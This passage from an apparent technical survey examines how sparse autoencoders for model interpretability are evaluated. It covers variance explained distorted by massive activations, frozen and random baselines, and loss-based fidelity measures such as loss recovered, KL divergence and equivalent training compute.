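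The score also depends on L0, because a dictionary that uses more latents per token can fit each activation more closely. Delisle and Tan measured two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Both have 16,000 latents, and they differ mainly in L0. The one with an L0 of 42 explained 75.5% of the variance, and the one with an L0 of 82 explained 79.4%. Larger dictionaries also raise the score, so two values are comparable only if the layer, tokens, dictionary size and L0 all match.

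### One direction can hold almost all the variance

The outliers, called massive activations, are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Early feed-forward layers produce them. They are connected with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention from later tokens regardless of the text's content. Because the same few dimensions are involved each time, the outliers lie roughly along one line, which becomes the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most.

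Delisle and Tan studied ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the models' middle layers, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Subtracting the mean does not remove the problem. In Pythia-1.4B, the mean points nearly along PC1 (cosine 0.949), but the outliers remain far from the mean after the subtraction.

To find out how well an SAE reconstructs everything else, split the error r = a − â into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. The two squared lengths add up to the squared length of r, by Pythagoras' theorem. Let w₁ be the share of the variance along PC1. Dividing each part of the error by the variance in the same part of the space gives two separate scores, FVU_PC1 and FVU_content, and the overall score is their weighted average:

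FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content.

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, because an error there costs so much. In these experiments it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. The formula gives 0.00037 / (1 − 0.99888) = 0.33, which means the SAE leaves a third of the remaining variance unexplained. The total FVU understates that error by a factor of about 890. The formula's approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio in every model that Delisle and Tan checked.

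| Model | Variance along PC1 | Variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has the highest variance explained in the table, and the Gemma-2-9B SAE has the lowest. But outside PC1, the Qwen SAE ranks last and the Gemma-2-9B SAE ranks above three of the others. All of these SAEs are small, with four latents per activation dimension, 64 active latents per token and five million training tokens, so larger ones may leave less of the content unexplained.

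Delisle and Tan call everything outside PC1 "content", and two of their experiments support the name. In the first, they trained simple classifiers on the activations for four text-classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic and reviews by sentiment. Average accuracy was between 38% and 40% with PC1 alone and between 79% and 86% with the full activation, and removing PC1 from the full activation made almost no difference. PC1 still matters for the models' own predictions. In the second experiment, replacing its coefficient in Qwen-2.5-7B with the average over all tokens raised the cross-entropy from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. The same replacement in GPT-2 raised it from 3.93 to 4.73, but replacing each coefficient with the average at the same position in the text raised it by only 0.004. PC1's contribution to GPT-2's predictions therefore depends almost entirely on the token's position. In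 Qwen, the position average still left the cross-entropy at 4.44, so PC1 carries something besides position there.

### How principal components compare

An unexplained third may mean that the SAE is poor or that the activations are hard to compress. A baseline helps distinguish the two. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with PCA, giving PCA 64 coefficients outside PC1. The fixed version uses the next 64 principal components for every token. The adaptive version uses whichever 64 components have the largest values on the current token, which is closer to what an SAE does.

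On GPT-2, fixed PCA left 54% of the content variance unexplained, adaptive PCA 36%, and the SAE 14%. On Qwen-2.5-7B the figures were 59%, 47% and 32%. The SAE left the least variance unexplained in all nine models tested, even though the comparison slightly favours PCA because the SAE has to use some of its 64 latents on PC1. A learned dictionary thus captures structure that perpendicular directions miss. But the SAE has four times as many directions available as the activation has dimensions, while PCA has at most one per dimension, so the result doesn't show that the SAE's directions are the ones the model uses.

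### Removing the dominant direction before training

As a correction, Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the PC1 component from every activation, training the SAE on what is left, and adding the component back before the activation goes on to the rest of the model. They call this PC1 bypass. It reduced the content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.330 to 0.218, and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other eight models in this comparison.

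The loss increase caused by inserting reconstructions also fell, by 44% in Qwen (from 0.115 to 0.065 nats) and by between 0.6% and 10.6% in the other models. One reason is that when a token has a massive activation, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents to reconstruct PC1, leaving almost none for the token's content. But such tokens are rare, and in GPT-2 about 84% of the improvement in content error came from ordinary tokens.

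Bypass also stores the PC1 coefficient, so it uses 65 numbers per token instead of 64. Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with 63 latents plus that coefficient. Qwen kept 99.4% of the improvement in content error, and the three other models tested kept 68–80%. But GPT-2's cross-entropy with reconstructions inserted was then slightly higher with bypass than with the standard SAE (4.116 against 4.114). Outside Qwen, bypass improves reconstruction too little for that to be the main reason to use it.

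Another correction, whitening, rescales the activations during training so that most directions have similar variance. On Qwen, it reduced content error by 39% and lowered the cross-entropy with reconstructions inserted from 2.505 to 2.465, but it multiplied the total FVU by 2.4. Selecting the SAE with the higher total variance explained would therefore mean choosing the one trained without whitening, even though its reconstructions damage the model's predictions more.

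### Latents that rebuild the same direction differently

The main argument for bypass concerns which latents look important. An SAE can produce the same vector from different sets of latents. For example, it can produce (16, 0) from one latent with direction (1, 0) and a score of 16, or from two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and a score of 10 each, because their second components cancel. Infinitely many other pairs also give zero error, and if an SAE only has to limit the number of active latents, its training doesn't favour one pair over another.

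If a researcher deletes one latent of the pair to measure its importance, the reconstruction becomes (8, −6). The first component is halved, and the second, which was zero in the activation, is now −6. The latent looks very important, largely because it no longer cancels its partner's second component. Delisle and Tan confirmed this on four models by deleting only the part of each important latent that is perpendicular to PC1, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

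Independently trained SAEs find different pairs. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random starting points and counted a latent as shared if another run contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the five most affected models, 47–63% of all latents were shared, but only 5–11% of the 50 most important ones were. With bypass, sharing among the top 50 rose to 73–99.5% in the models that had shown the problem. Leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking had a similar effect and required no retraining. Over the whole dictionary, sharing stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain the instability of the most important latents but not of SAEs in general.

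The results also depend on the method of deletion. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan replaced each active score with another positive score of the same latent instead of zero. Sharing among the top 50 was then 83% even without bypass. On Pythia-1.4B, it was only 27.5% without bypass, compared with 95.5% with bypass.

Variance explained doesn't measure any of this. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the total size of the scores, which is lower for the aligned latent in the example than for the pair (16 against 20), top-50 sharing on GPT-2 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The content FVU only fell from 0.1394 to 0.1387. Two dictionaries can therefore have the same reconstruction quality, inside and outside PC1, but share almost none of the latents that a researcher would look at first.

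### Where the effect is small

Many published scores are less distorted than the Qwen example suggests, because the people who train SAEs often exclude or rescale the outliers. Delisle and Tan divided the content FVU of each released dictionary they tested by its total FVU, so a ratio of 1 means no distortion. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The OpenAI SAEs first rescale every activation to the same length. If we measure one of them on the original activations, the ratio is 10.9.

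For Gemma Scope 2, the later collection for the Gemma 3 models, the median ratio was 2.1. One of its middle-layer dictionaries explains 87.6% of the variance overall and 72.6% outside PC1. The largest ratios, from 92 to 220, came from early and middle layers in Qwen Scope, whose makers removed extreme activations during training. On text that still contains these activations, one dictionary did slightly worse than predicting the mean, with a total FVU of 1.02. Excluding about 0.8% of the tokens lowered the ratios to about 1.03. These SAEs describe ordinary tokens adequately, but not the tokens that the model's attention sinks depend on.

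The simplest remedy is to exclude the first position, but it works only in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, and it had a similar effect in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%, and in Pythia-1.4B it fell only from 96% to 92%, because massive activations occur at other positions too. In Llama, the remedy also depends on the special start marker that normally precedes a text. Without the marker, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance after the first position was excluded.

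In the two Gemma 2 models, content error is only 3.3 and 4.5 times the total, and the most important latents were stable from the start. The effect also varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% a few layers later, and 6% after the final normalisation. Anyone using variance explained should therefore measure w₁ at the layer and on the tokens they are studying, which takes one PCA.

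Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2, a vision transformer, some background patches have very large activations, and PC1 holds 96% of the variance. An SAE explained 98.7% of the variance but left 34% of the content unexplained. In a version of the network with registers, which are extra tokens that take over the role of these patches, PC1 held only 4% of the variance. The variance explained fell to 57%, while the share of content left unexplained rose only to 44%.

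### Good reconstruction without the true features

Content FVU is a better measure of reconstruction, but it doesn't show whether the dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of about 20 of them, with random strengths. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match how the data was built. A feature counts as recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction.

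In the first version, all features are equally common. Three of the types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK allows exactly the same number of active latents on every input, while BatchTopK, for example, enforces the limit only on average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions.

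In the second version, some features are active on about one input in 16 and others on one in 300,000, to mimic real language, whose features are also thought to have very unequal frequencies. All four types now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features produce nearly 60% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore recover those, fit the rest only roughly, and still score well, because a rare feature adds almost nothing to the average even if it is decisive on the few inputs where it occurs.

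The artificial activations are exact sums of a few features, so a dictionary that contained the true features and always picked the right ones would explain all of the variance. A score of 71% therefore shows that something is missing. With a real model, though, we don't know the highest attainable score. The artificial features also occur independently of one another. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations between features would only make recovery harder, which fits the earlier result that concepts are easiest to identify when they are independent.

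### Dictionaries of random directions

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues used baselines that should do poorly. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and restricted what part of each SAE could learn. In one version, the decoder directions stay at their random initial values, so training can change only which latents activate and how strongly. In another, the encoder directions stay random, so chance largely determines which inputs activate a latent. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random initial direction must stay at least 0.8.

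The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160. The probing column shows how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as a text's language or sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing column measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
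| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A dictionary of random directions thus explains more than half of the variance. The number of directions helps, because an encoder that can choose 160 out of 73,728 directions for each token will often find some that fit. Matching the covariance of the activations also helps. The random directions of the frozen decoder in the table came from a distribution with that covariance. With directions spread evenly over the whole space, variance explained was only 0.430.

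Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong for variance explained. A drop from 0.852 to 0.785 increases the unexplained part by 45%, and with a frozen decoder it almost triples. In their significance tests, variance explained separated the trained SAEs from the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, compared with 21 for probing and 20 for editing, which makes it the most sensitive of these measures to whether the SAE has learned.

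The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. A direction that turns towards one of the model's features can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any random starting point, which rules out a close match. But a cosine of 0.6 may be enough to make a latent respond to the right inputs.

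Variance explained was still 0.691 under a stricter limit that kept the cosine at or above 0.95, so that each direction could turn by at most 18 degrees. Ordinary training seems to begin in a similar way. After 5% of the training steps, a fully trainable JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. Much of a high score can therefore come from many small adjustments to arbitrary directions.

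### Trained and random networks

Another null test randomises the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and on versions saved before any training. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's usual input vector, so a word no longer had a consistent representation.

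Variance explained for the random networks was generally closer to the trained network's than to the control's. The same was true of automatic interpretability scores, especially in the larger models. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a good score on either measure is not evidence that an SAE has found learned computations.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may be faithfully interpreting a simple computation in the random network. Even with random weights, a network passes on which token it has read, and tokens are sparse because each position holds only one out of tens of thousands. They also found a difference that the standard scores don't capture. In the trained network, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few specific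 tokens at every depth.

Massive activations complicate the comparison between trained and untrained networks. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component holds 4–5% of the variance in an untrained Pythia-160M, compared with 92% in the middle of the trained one. If an evaluation includes the outlier tokens, the two networks may have similar totals but different errors on the content.

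### What defenders of SAEs can reply

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier null tests that favored SAEs. In one, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. In the other, interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues respond that useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way that words are, and that in their own experiments the gap between trained and random networks was also wider for smaller models.

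Another reply is that latents should be judged as a group, because several may span the right subspace even if none matches a feature by itself. In support, Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual latents often failed to recur between training runs but the subspaces they spanned largely did. Korznikov and colleagues object that researchers label, delete and amplify latents one at a time. They also tested groups of five latents, and the best frozen SAE was only 3–8% behind the fully trained one. But five latents are too few to settle whether a whole dictionary captures the right subspaces.

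The fault may also lie in how people train SAEs. *Aligned Training* traces part of the instability to the fact that standard training lets the direction an SAE uses to detect a latent differ from the direction it uses to write the latent back. Its method forces the inner product of the two directions to equal 1. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this generally raised variance explained at the same L0 and made separate training runs agree more closely. TopK's success on equally common artificial features also shows that an SAE's design can determine whether it recovers the true features. But that advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the trained one.

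Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend reporting frozen baselines beside every new SAE, because a large margin over those baselines would be better evidence of learned features than the score alone. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE's variance explained was 0.07 higher than the soft-frozen decoder's and 0.28 higher than the frozen decoder's.

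## How much of the model's performance survives when reconstructions replace its activations?

Variance explained weights errors of the same length equally in every direction, but the head may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. To see how the errors affect a language model's predictions, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions and run the rest of the model.

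### Three runs on the same text

Loss recovered compares the cross-entropy L of three runs on the same text: a clean run, a reconstruction run, in which â replaces a at the chosen layer for every token, and a deletion run, in which zeros usually take the place of a. The formula is

loss recovered = (L_deletion − L_reconstruction) / (L_deletion − L_clean).

The score is 1 if the reconstructions cost nothing, 0 if they do as much damage as deletion, and negative if they do more. Subtracting it from 1 leaves

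(L_reconstruction − L_clean) / (L_deletion − L_clean),

which is the loss increase divided by the damage from deletion. The dictionary affects only the top of this fraction. The bottom depends on the model, the layer, the text and the kind of deletion, so the score can rise without any improvement in the dictionary.

### How the baseline sets the score

Suppose the cross-entropy is 3.0 nats with the original activations, 3.3 with reconstructions and 12.0 when zeros replace the activations. Loss recovered is (12.0 − 3.3)/(12.0 − 3.0), or 96.7%. If replacing the activations with their mean instead of zeros gives a cross-entropy of 6.0, the score for the same dictionary and reconstructions falls to (6.0 − 3.3)/(6.0 − 3.0), or 90%.

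A useless dictionary can score well when the baseline replaces activations with zeros. If the model's loss is 3.0 with its original activations, 12.0 with zeros and 6.0 with the mean activation, a dictionary that ignored its input and always returned the mean would explain none of the variance but recover (12.0 − 6.0)/(12.0 − 3.0), or 67%, of the loss. A loss of 12.0 is also worse than the loss from giving every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability, which is ln 50,000 = 10.8 nats and would count as recovering 13%.

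Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, also object that setting the activation to zero does so much damage that even a poor account of the model's behaviour can score highly. Zeros are still a common baseline, used in *Aligned Training* and in Mendoza-Smith's *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

The damage from deletion also depends on where in the model the SAE sits. A transformer's layers read from and add to a running sum called the residual stream (unrelated to the unexplained residual r). Setting the residual stream to zero removes the output of all earlier layers, while setting the output of one attention or feed-forward block to zero removes only what that block adds. If deleting one block's output raises the loss by 0.2 nats and inserting its reconstruction raises it by 0.05, loss recovered is 75%. This is far below the 96.7%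 in the example above, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by only a sixth as much.

Some papers divide one SAE's score by another's, which makes the increase in loss even harder to see. Mendoza-Smith's SAEs save memory by allowing each latent's direction only a few non-zero entries. With seven entries per latent on Qwen2.5-3B, the decoder has 293 times fewer learned values than a standard one, and the SAE's loss recovered is 84% of the standard SAE's. If the standard SAE scored 95%, the smaller one would score about 80%. With a deletion damage of 9 nats, as in the example, the loss would increase by 0.45 nats with the standard SAE and by 1.8 nats, four times as much, with the smaller one.

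### Loss increase and perplexity

The loss increase, L_reconstruction − L_clean, avoids these problems because it doesn't use the deletion run. In the example it is 0.3 nats. Its size is easier to judge after converting the losses to perplexity, e^L, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. The clean model's perplexity is e^3.0 = 20.1, and reconstructions raise it to e^3.3 = 27.1. A rise of 0.3 nats multiplies perplexity by e^0.3 = 1.35, whatever the starting loss. Equivalently, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens falls by 26%.

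Delisle and Tan call the loss increase the "splice cost." They measured 0.115 nats for their standard Qwen-2.5-7B SAE, a 12% rise in perplexity, and 0.065 nats with PC1 bypass, a 7% rise.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also use the loss increase, together with FVU, as a main measure of fidelity in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*. The paper evaluates the collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. They averaged both measures over 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding padding and the markers for the start and end of a text. They plot the results against L0 because the collection contains dictionaries with many sizes and sparsity levels. In the 1-billion-parameter model, higher L0 and wider dictionaries gave better fidelity.

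McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently increased loss more than SAEs on attention or feed-forward outputs, although FVU was roughly the same at all three sites. The residual stream carries the combined output of all earlier layers, so an error of the same relative size disturbs more of what the later layers need. Dividing each loss increase by the increase from deleting the activations could hide this difference or reverse it, as the 75% example shows.

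Results still depend on the evaluation settings. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, Delisle and Tan up to 128, and McDougall and colleagues 1,024. In a longer passage, predictions can draw on more context, but the reconstructions have altered the activations of more of those earlier tokens. Leaving the first token out of the average does not remove its influence on later tokens if the reconstruction still replaces its massive activation.

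### How much less training would do the same damage?

A loss increase in nats does not show how much of a model's ability is gone. Large models differ from somewhat smaller ones by modest amounts of average loss, so an increase of a few tenths of a nat may undo most of what extra training achieved. Gao and colleagues therefore propose translating the loss into training compute, meaning the amount of calculation needed to train a language model that is only as good as the original with reconstructions inserted.

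To answer this, one needs the losses of a family of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. These losses usually lie near a smooth curve. One finds the point on the curve where the loss equals L_reconstruction and divides the compute at that point by the compute of the original model. Suppose the curve is

L(C) = 3.0 × (C/C₀)^−0.05,

where C₀ is the original model's compute. A loss of 3.3 then corresponds to C/C₀ = (3.3/3.0)^−20 = 0.15. The reconstructions have made the model as weak as one trained with 15% of the compute. The table applies the same curve to other losses and compares the result with the two versions of loss recovered.

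| Loss with reconstructions | Perplexity | Loss recovered (zeros) | Loss recovered (mean) | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 20.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.1 | 22.2 | 98.9% | 96.7% | 52% |
| 3.3 | 27.1 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 15% |
| 4.0 | 54.6 | 88.9% | 66.7% | 0.3% |

Gao and colleagues applied the measure to their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents. They trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's residual-stream activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the network. With zeros as the baseline, loss recovered was 98.2%. But GPT-4's loss with the reconstructions matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A reader who saw only the 98.2% figure would probably think the SAE had captured almost everything.

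These figures date from 2024 and show how the choice of measure affects the result, rather than how good SAEs are now. The equivalent compute also depends on how steep the curve is. If the exponent in the example were −0.1 instead of −0.05, a loss of 3.3 would correspond to 39% of the compute instead of 15%. Researchers working on a single released model may not have enough comparable models to draw the curve.

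Equivalent compute is also calculated from average loss, so two models can get the same value even if they fail in different ways. A model with a tenth of the training might be somewhat worse at everything, whereas a model running on SAE reconstructions might preserve grammar almost perfectly and lose a few specialised skills.

### Comparing the whole prediction

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With the reconstruction inserted, it gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is 0.69 nats in both runs, so the loss increase is zero even though the second and third tokens have swapped probabilities.

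The KL divergence, which FACE uses to compare the outputs of image classifiers, takes the whole prediction into account. If P and Q are the predictions before and after the replacement,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. In the example it is 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.1 × ln ¼ = 0.42 nats.

Averaging over a lot of text brings the two measures closer together. If the three tokens follow this context 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the average loss increase is the same sum as the KL divergence, 0.42. In general, the expected loss increase equals the KL divergence when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If the true frequencies were 50%, 25% and 25%, the average loss increase would be zero, because the higher loss on the second token would be cancelled by the lower loss on the third.

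The two measures therefore differ where the original model is wrong. A reconstruction that corrects a mistake lowers the cross-entropy but raises the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the better choice for explaining the model rather than improving it, for the same reason that Feng and colleagues compare concepts with the model's own output instead of the true label. Gao and colleagues report both measures, and some researchers also train SAEs to keep the KL divergence low.

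### Scores on tasks

One can also test the model on language benchmarks with the reconstructions inserted. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites Anders and Bloom (2024) for measurements of this kind. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret than nats, but they can be less sensitive. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the correct answer can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the score, as long as it remains the most likely option.

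Tasks with long answers can magnify small errors. Suppose a calculation takes 20 tokens that must all be right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it completes 82% of the calculations. If reconstructions lower that probability to 0.97, it completes only 54%. But the loss on these tokens rises by ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.02 nats, which would look negligible in an average.

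Cross-entropy also doesn't capture some of the damage to generated text. Researchers measure it by giving the model the correct preceding text at every position, but a model that writes its own answer has to continue from its earlier mistakes. Performance on tasks that require several correct steps could therefore fall substantially even if the loss rises only slightly.

### Are an SAE's errors worse than random ones?

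A loss increase may be due only to the size of the reconstruction errors. To separate the effect of their size from that of their direction, Wes Gurnee compared them in 2024 with random errors of the same length. In the earlier two-number example, the SAE's error moves the activation (4, 5) by 1.12 to (3, 4.5), which changes the head's output. A random error of the same length would change the output only about 35% of the time, because most directions leave the first number above the head's threshold of 3.5.

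Gurnee ran this comparison on GPT-2 small with 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, using residual-stream SAEs with 32 latents per activation dimension. At every layer, the reconstructions changed the predictions more than random errors did. The average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and the gap in loss increase was similar. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

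Gurnee found that the result was not caused by shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs trained with a penalty on their scores to produce reconstructions that are too short. It was also not explained by the possibility that an SAE's errors at different tokens might reinforce one another, while random errors are independent. When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the divergence at that token was still more than twice as high for the SAE as for the random error. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and may be missing important parts of what the model represents.

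The random errors in this comparison were equally likely to point in any direction, so they disturb the model's predictions unusually little. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions. If the predictions depended mainly on 50 of them, on average only 50/768, or 6.5%, of a random error's squared length would lie in those 50. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an error that varies in the same way may be more likely to affect something the model uses.

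Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with more realistic errors. They built on work by Heimersheim and Mendel, who had moved each activation a towards a randomly generated one, x, with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A flaw in that method is that it also weakens the original activation. Moving a fifth of the way from a to x, for example, gives 0.8a + 0.2x, which weakens everything in a by a fifth. Lee and Heimersheim instead took the difference between two randomly generated activations, scaled it to the length of the SAE's error, and added it to a. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other tokens.

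Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that SAE errors do much more damage than random errors with no preferred direction. Either of their realistic baselines generally gave an average KL divergence closer to the SAE's, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same as for SAEs at a range of L0 values. But the results varied considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. The realistic baselines therefore remove much of Gurnee's gap, but do not show that it disappears at every layer.

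Massive activations could complicate this baseline too. If Lee and Heimersheim's covariance estimate included the first position of each text, their generated activations would differ mainly along the first principal component, where SAEs make almost no errors. The results with real activations suggest this is not the main explanation. Differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between generated ones, even though only about one pair of real activations in 64 would include a first position in sequences of 128 tokens.

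Gurnee's measurements still hold, but his word for the errors, "pathological", no longer seems justified in general. SAE errors are still far from harmless. At layer 6, they do about as much damage as the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the same length as the error. We would expect less damage if the SAE preserved the directions that matter most for the predictions and made its errors elsewhere.

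Lee and Heimersheim also found that the direction of the errors depends on sparsity. When they scaled the errors of ordinary SAEs to the same length, the errors of sparser SAEs (those with a lower L0) changed the predictions more. Sparser SAEs also usually make larger errors, so both the size and the direction of their errors can increase the loss. All of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, and Lee and Heimersheim caution that averages may oversimplify the pattern, which was less clear in the individual curves they examined.

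### What an average can hide

Loss recovered, loss increase and mean KL divergence are all based on averages over tokens, so large errors on a small share of tokens can barely change them. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test set come from medical notes, and an SAE raises the loss by 5 nats on those tokens and by 0.05 nats on all the others. The average increase is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.10 nats. With a deletion damage of 9 nats, loss recovered is 98.9%. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.10 nats on every token would get the same score. But with the first SAE, perplexity on the medical notes is about 150 times as high as before, so the reconstructions are of little use for studying how the model processes those notes.

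Separate scores for different kinds of text would reveal the problem. *Beyond Redundancy* trains SAEs for GPT-2 on general web text and tests them on similar text and on biomedical questions. Its own design divides the dictionary into groups of latents, called experts, and uses several experts for each token. Loss recovered for this design followed very similar trends on both kinds of text as the number of active experts changed, so this test gives no sign of a hidden loss on biomedical text. However, an older design that uses only one expert per token fell further behind in reconstruction error on the biomedical questions, especially at an L0 of 32 or more. A ranking of SAEs on general text may therefore not hold on specialised text.

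Loss recovered can make it harder to compare different kinds of text, because deleting the activations raises the loss by a different amount on each. If deletion raises the loss by 9 nats on web text but only 5 on biomedical questions, reconstructions that raise it by 0.3 nats on both score 96.7% and 94%, even though they did the same damage. Reporting the loss increase for each kind of text avoids this confusion.

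Most of the published figures for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs come from text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, which McDougall and colleagues use for evaluation unless they note otherwise. For the versions of Gemma 3 trained to follow instructions, they trained the SAEs further on conversations, using prompts from public datasets and the models' own replies. A small increase in loss on pretraining text does not show how well an SAE preserves the model's performance in a conversation.

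The damage may also be uneven within ordinary text. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the effect of the SAE's error with the effects of 500 random errors of the same length. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, but many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between SAE and random damage at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers. The gap was unrelated to how common a token was, so it seemed to depend on context rather than on rare words.

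Because of this unevenness, Gurnee also reported the 99.9th percentile of the KL divergence, which only one token in a thousand exceeds. A large loss on 1% of tokens, as in the medical example, would clearly raise that value, but damage to a behaviour that occurs once in a million tokens could go unnoticed.

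## When do the three measures agree, and why do they come apart?

A set of concepts can score well on one measure and badly on another because the measures make different comparisons and let different parts of the calculation change. In the table, "prediction recovered" is Yeh and colleagues' score.

| | Prediction recovered | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the concepts must account for | Correct predictions | The activations' variation across inputs | The model's cross-entropy |
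| What the investigator fits, given the concepts | A map from concept scores to an activation | Nothing | Nothing |
| What stays fixed | The head | The reconstruction (the head plays no part) | The reconstruction and the head |
| Score of 0 | Random guessing | The mean activation for every input | A deleted activation |
| Score of 1 | The original model's accuracy | Exact reconstruction | The original model's loss |
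| What the score misses | Whether the head uses the concepts or they only correlate with its output | Whether the head uses what the reconstruction leaves out | Whether the output comes about by the same internal route |

All three scores are perfect when the reconstruction is exact. Kůr and colleagues prove that a small enough reconstruction error keeps the errors in the output small. But a large reconstruction error is compatible with any result for the output.

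### From reconstruction error to prediction error

The proof uses three errors. For each, one takes the length of a difference on every input, squares it, averages the squares, and takes the square root:

RE = √E‖a − â‖²

FE = √E‖h(a) − h(â)‖²

MCE = min over q of √E‖h(a) − q(s)‖²

RE is the reconstruction error and FE is the fidelity error. MCE is the model completeness error, in which q may be any function at all of the concept scores s. The result is

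MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE.

The left-hand inequality holds because decoding the scores into â and applying the head is one way to compute an output from the scores. This makes it a candidate for q, and the best candidate does at least as well as this one.

In the right-hand inequality, L is the head's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the head can stretch the distance between two activations. If a and â are 0.2 apart and L is 3, their outputs are at most 0.6 apart. The distance between outputs is at most L times the distance between activations for every input, so the same bound holds for the root mean squares of these distances.

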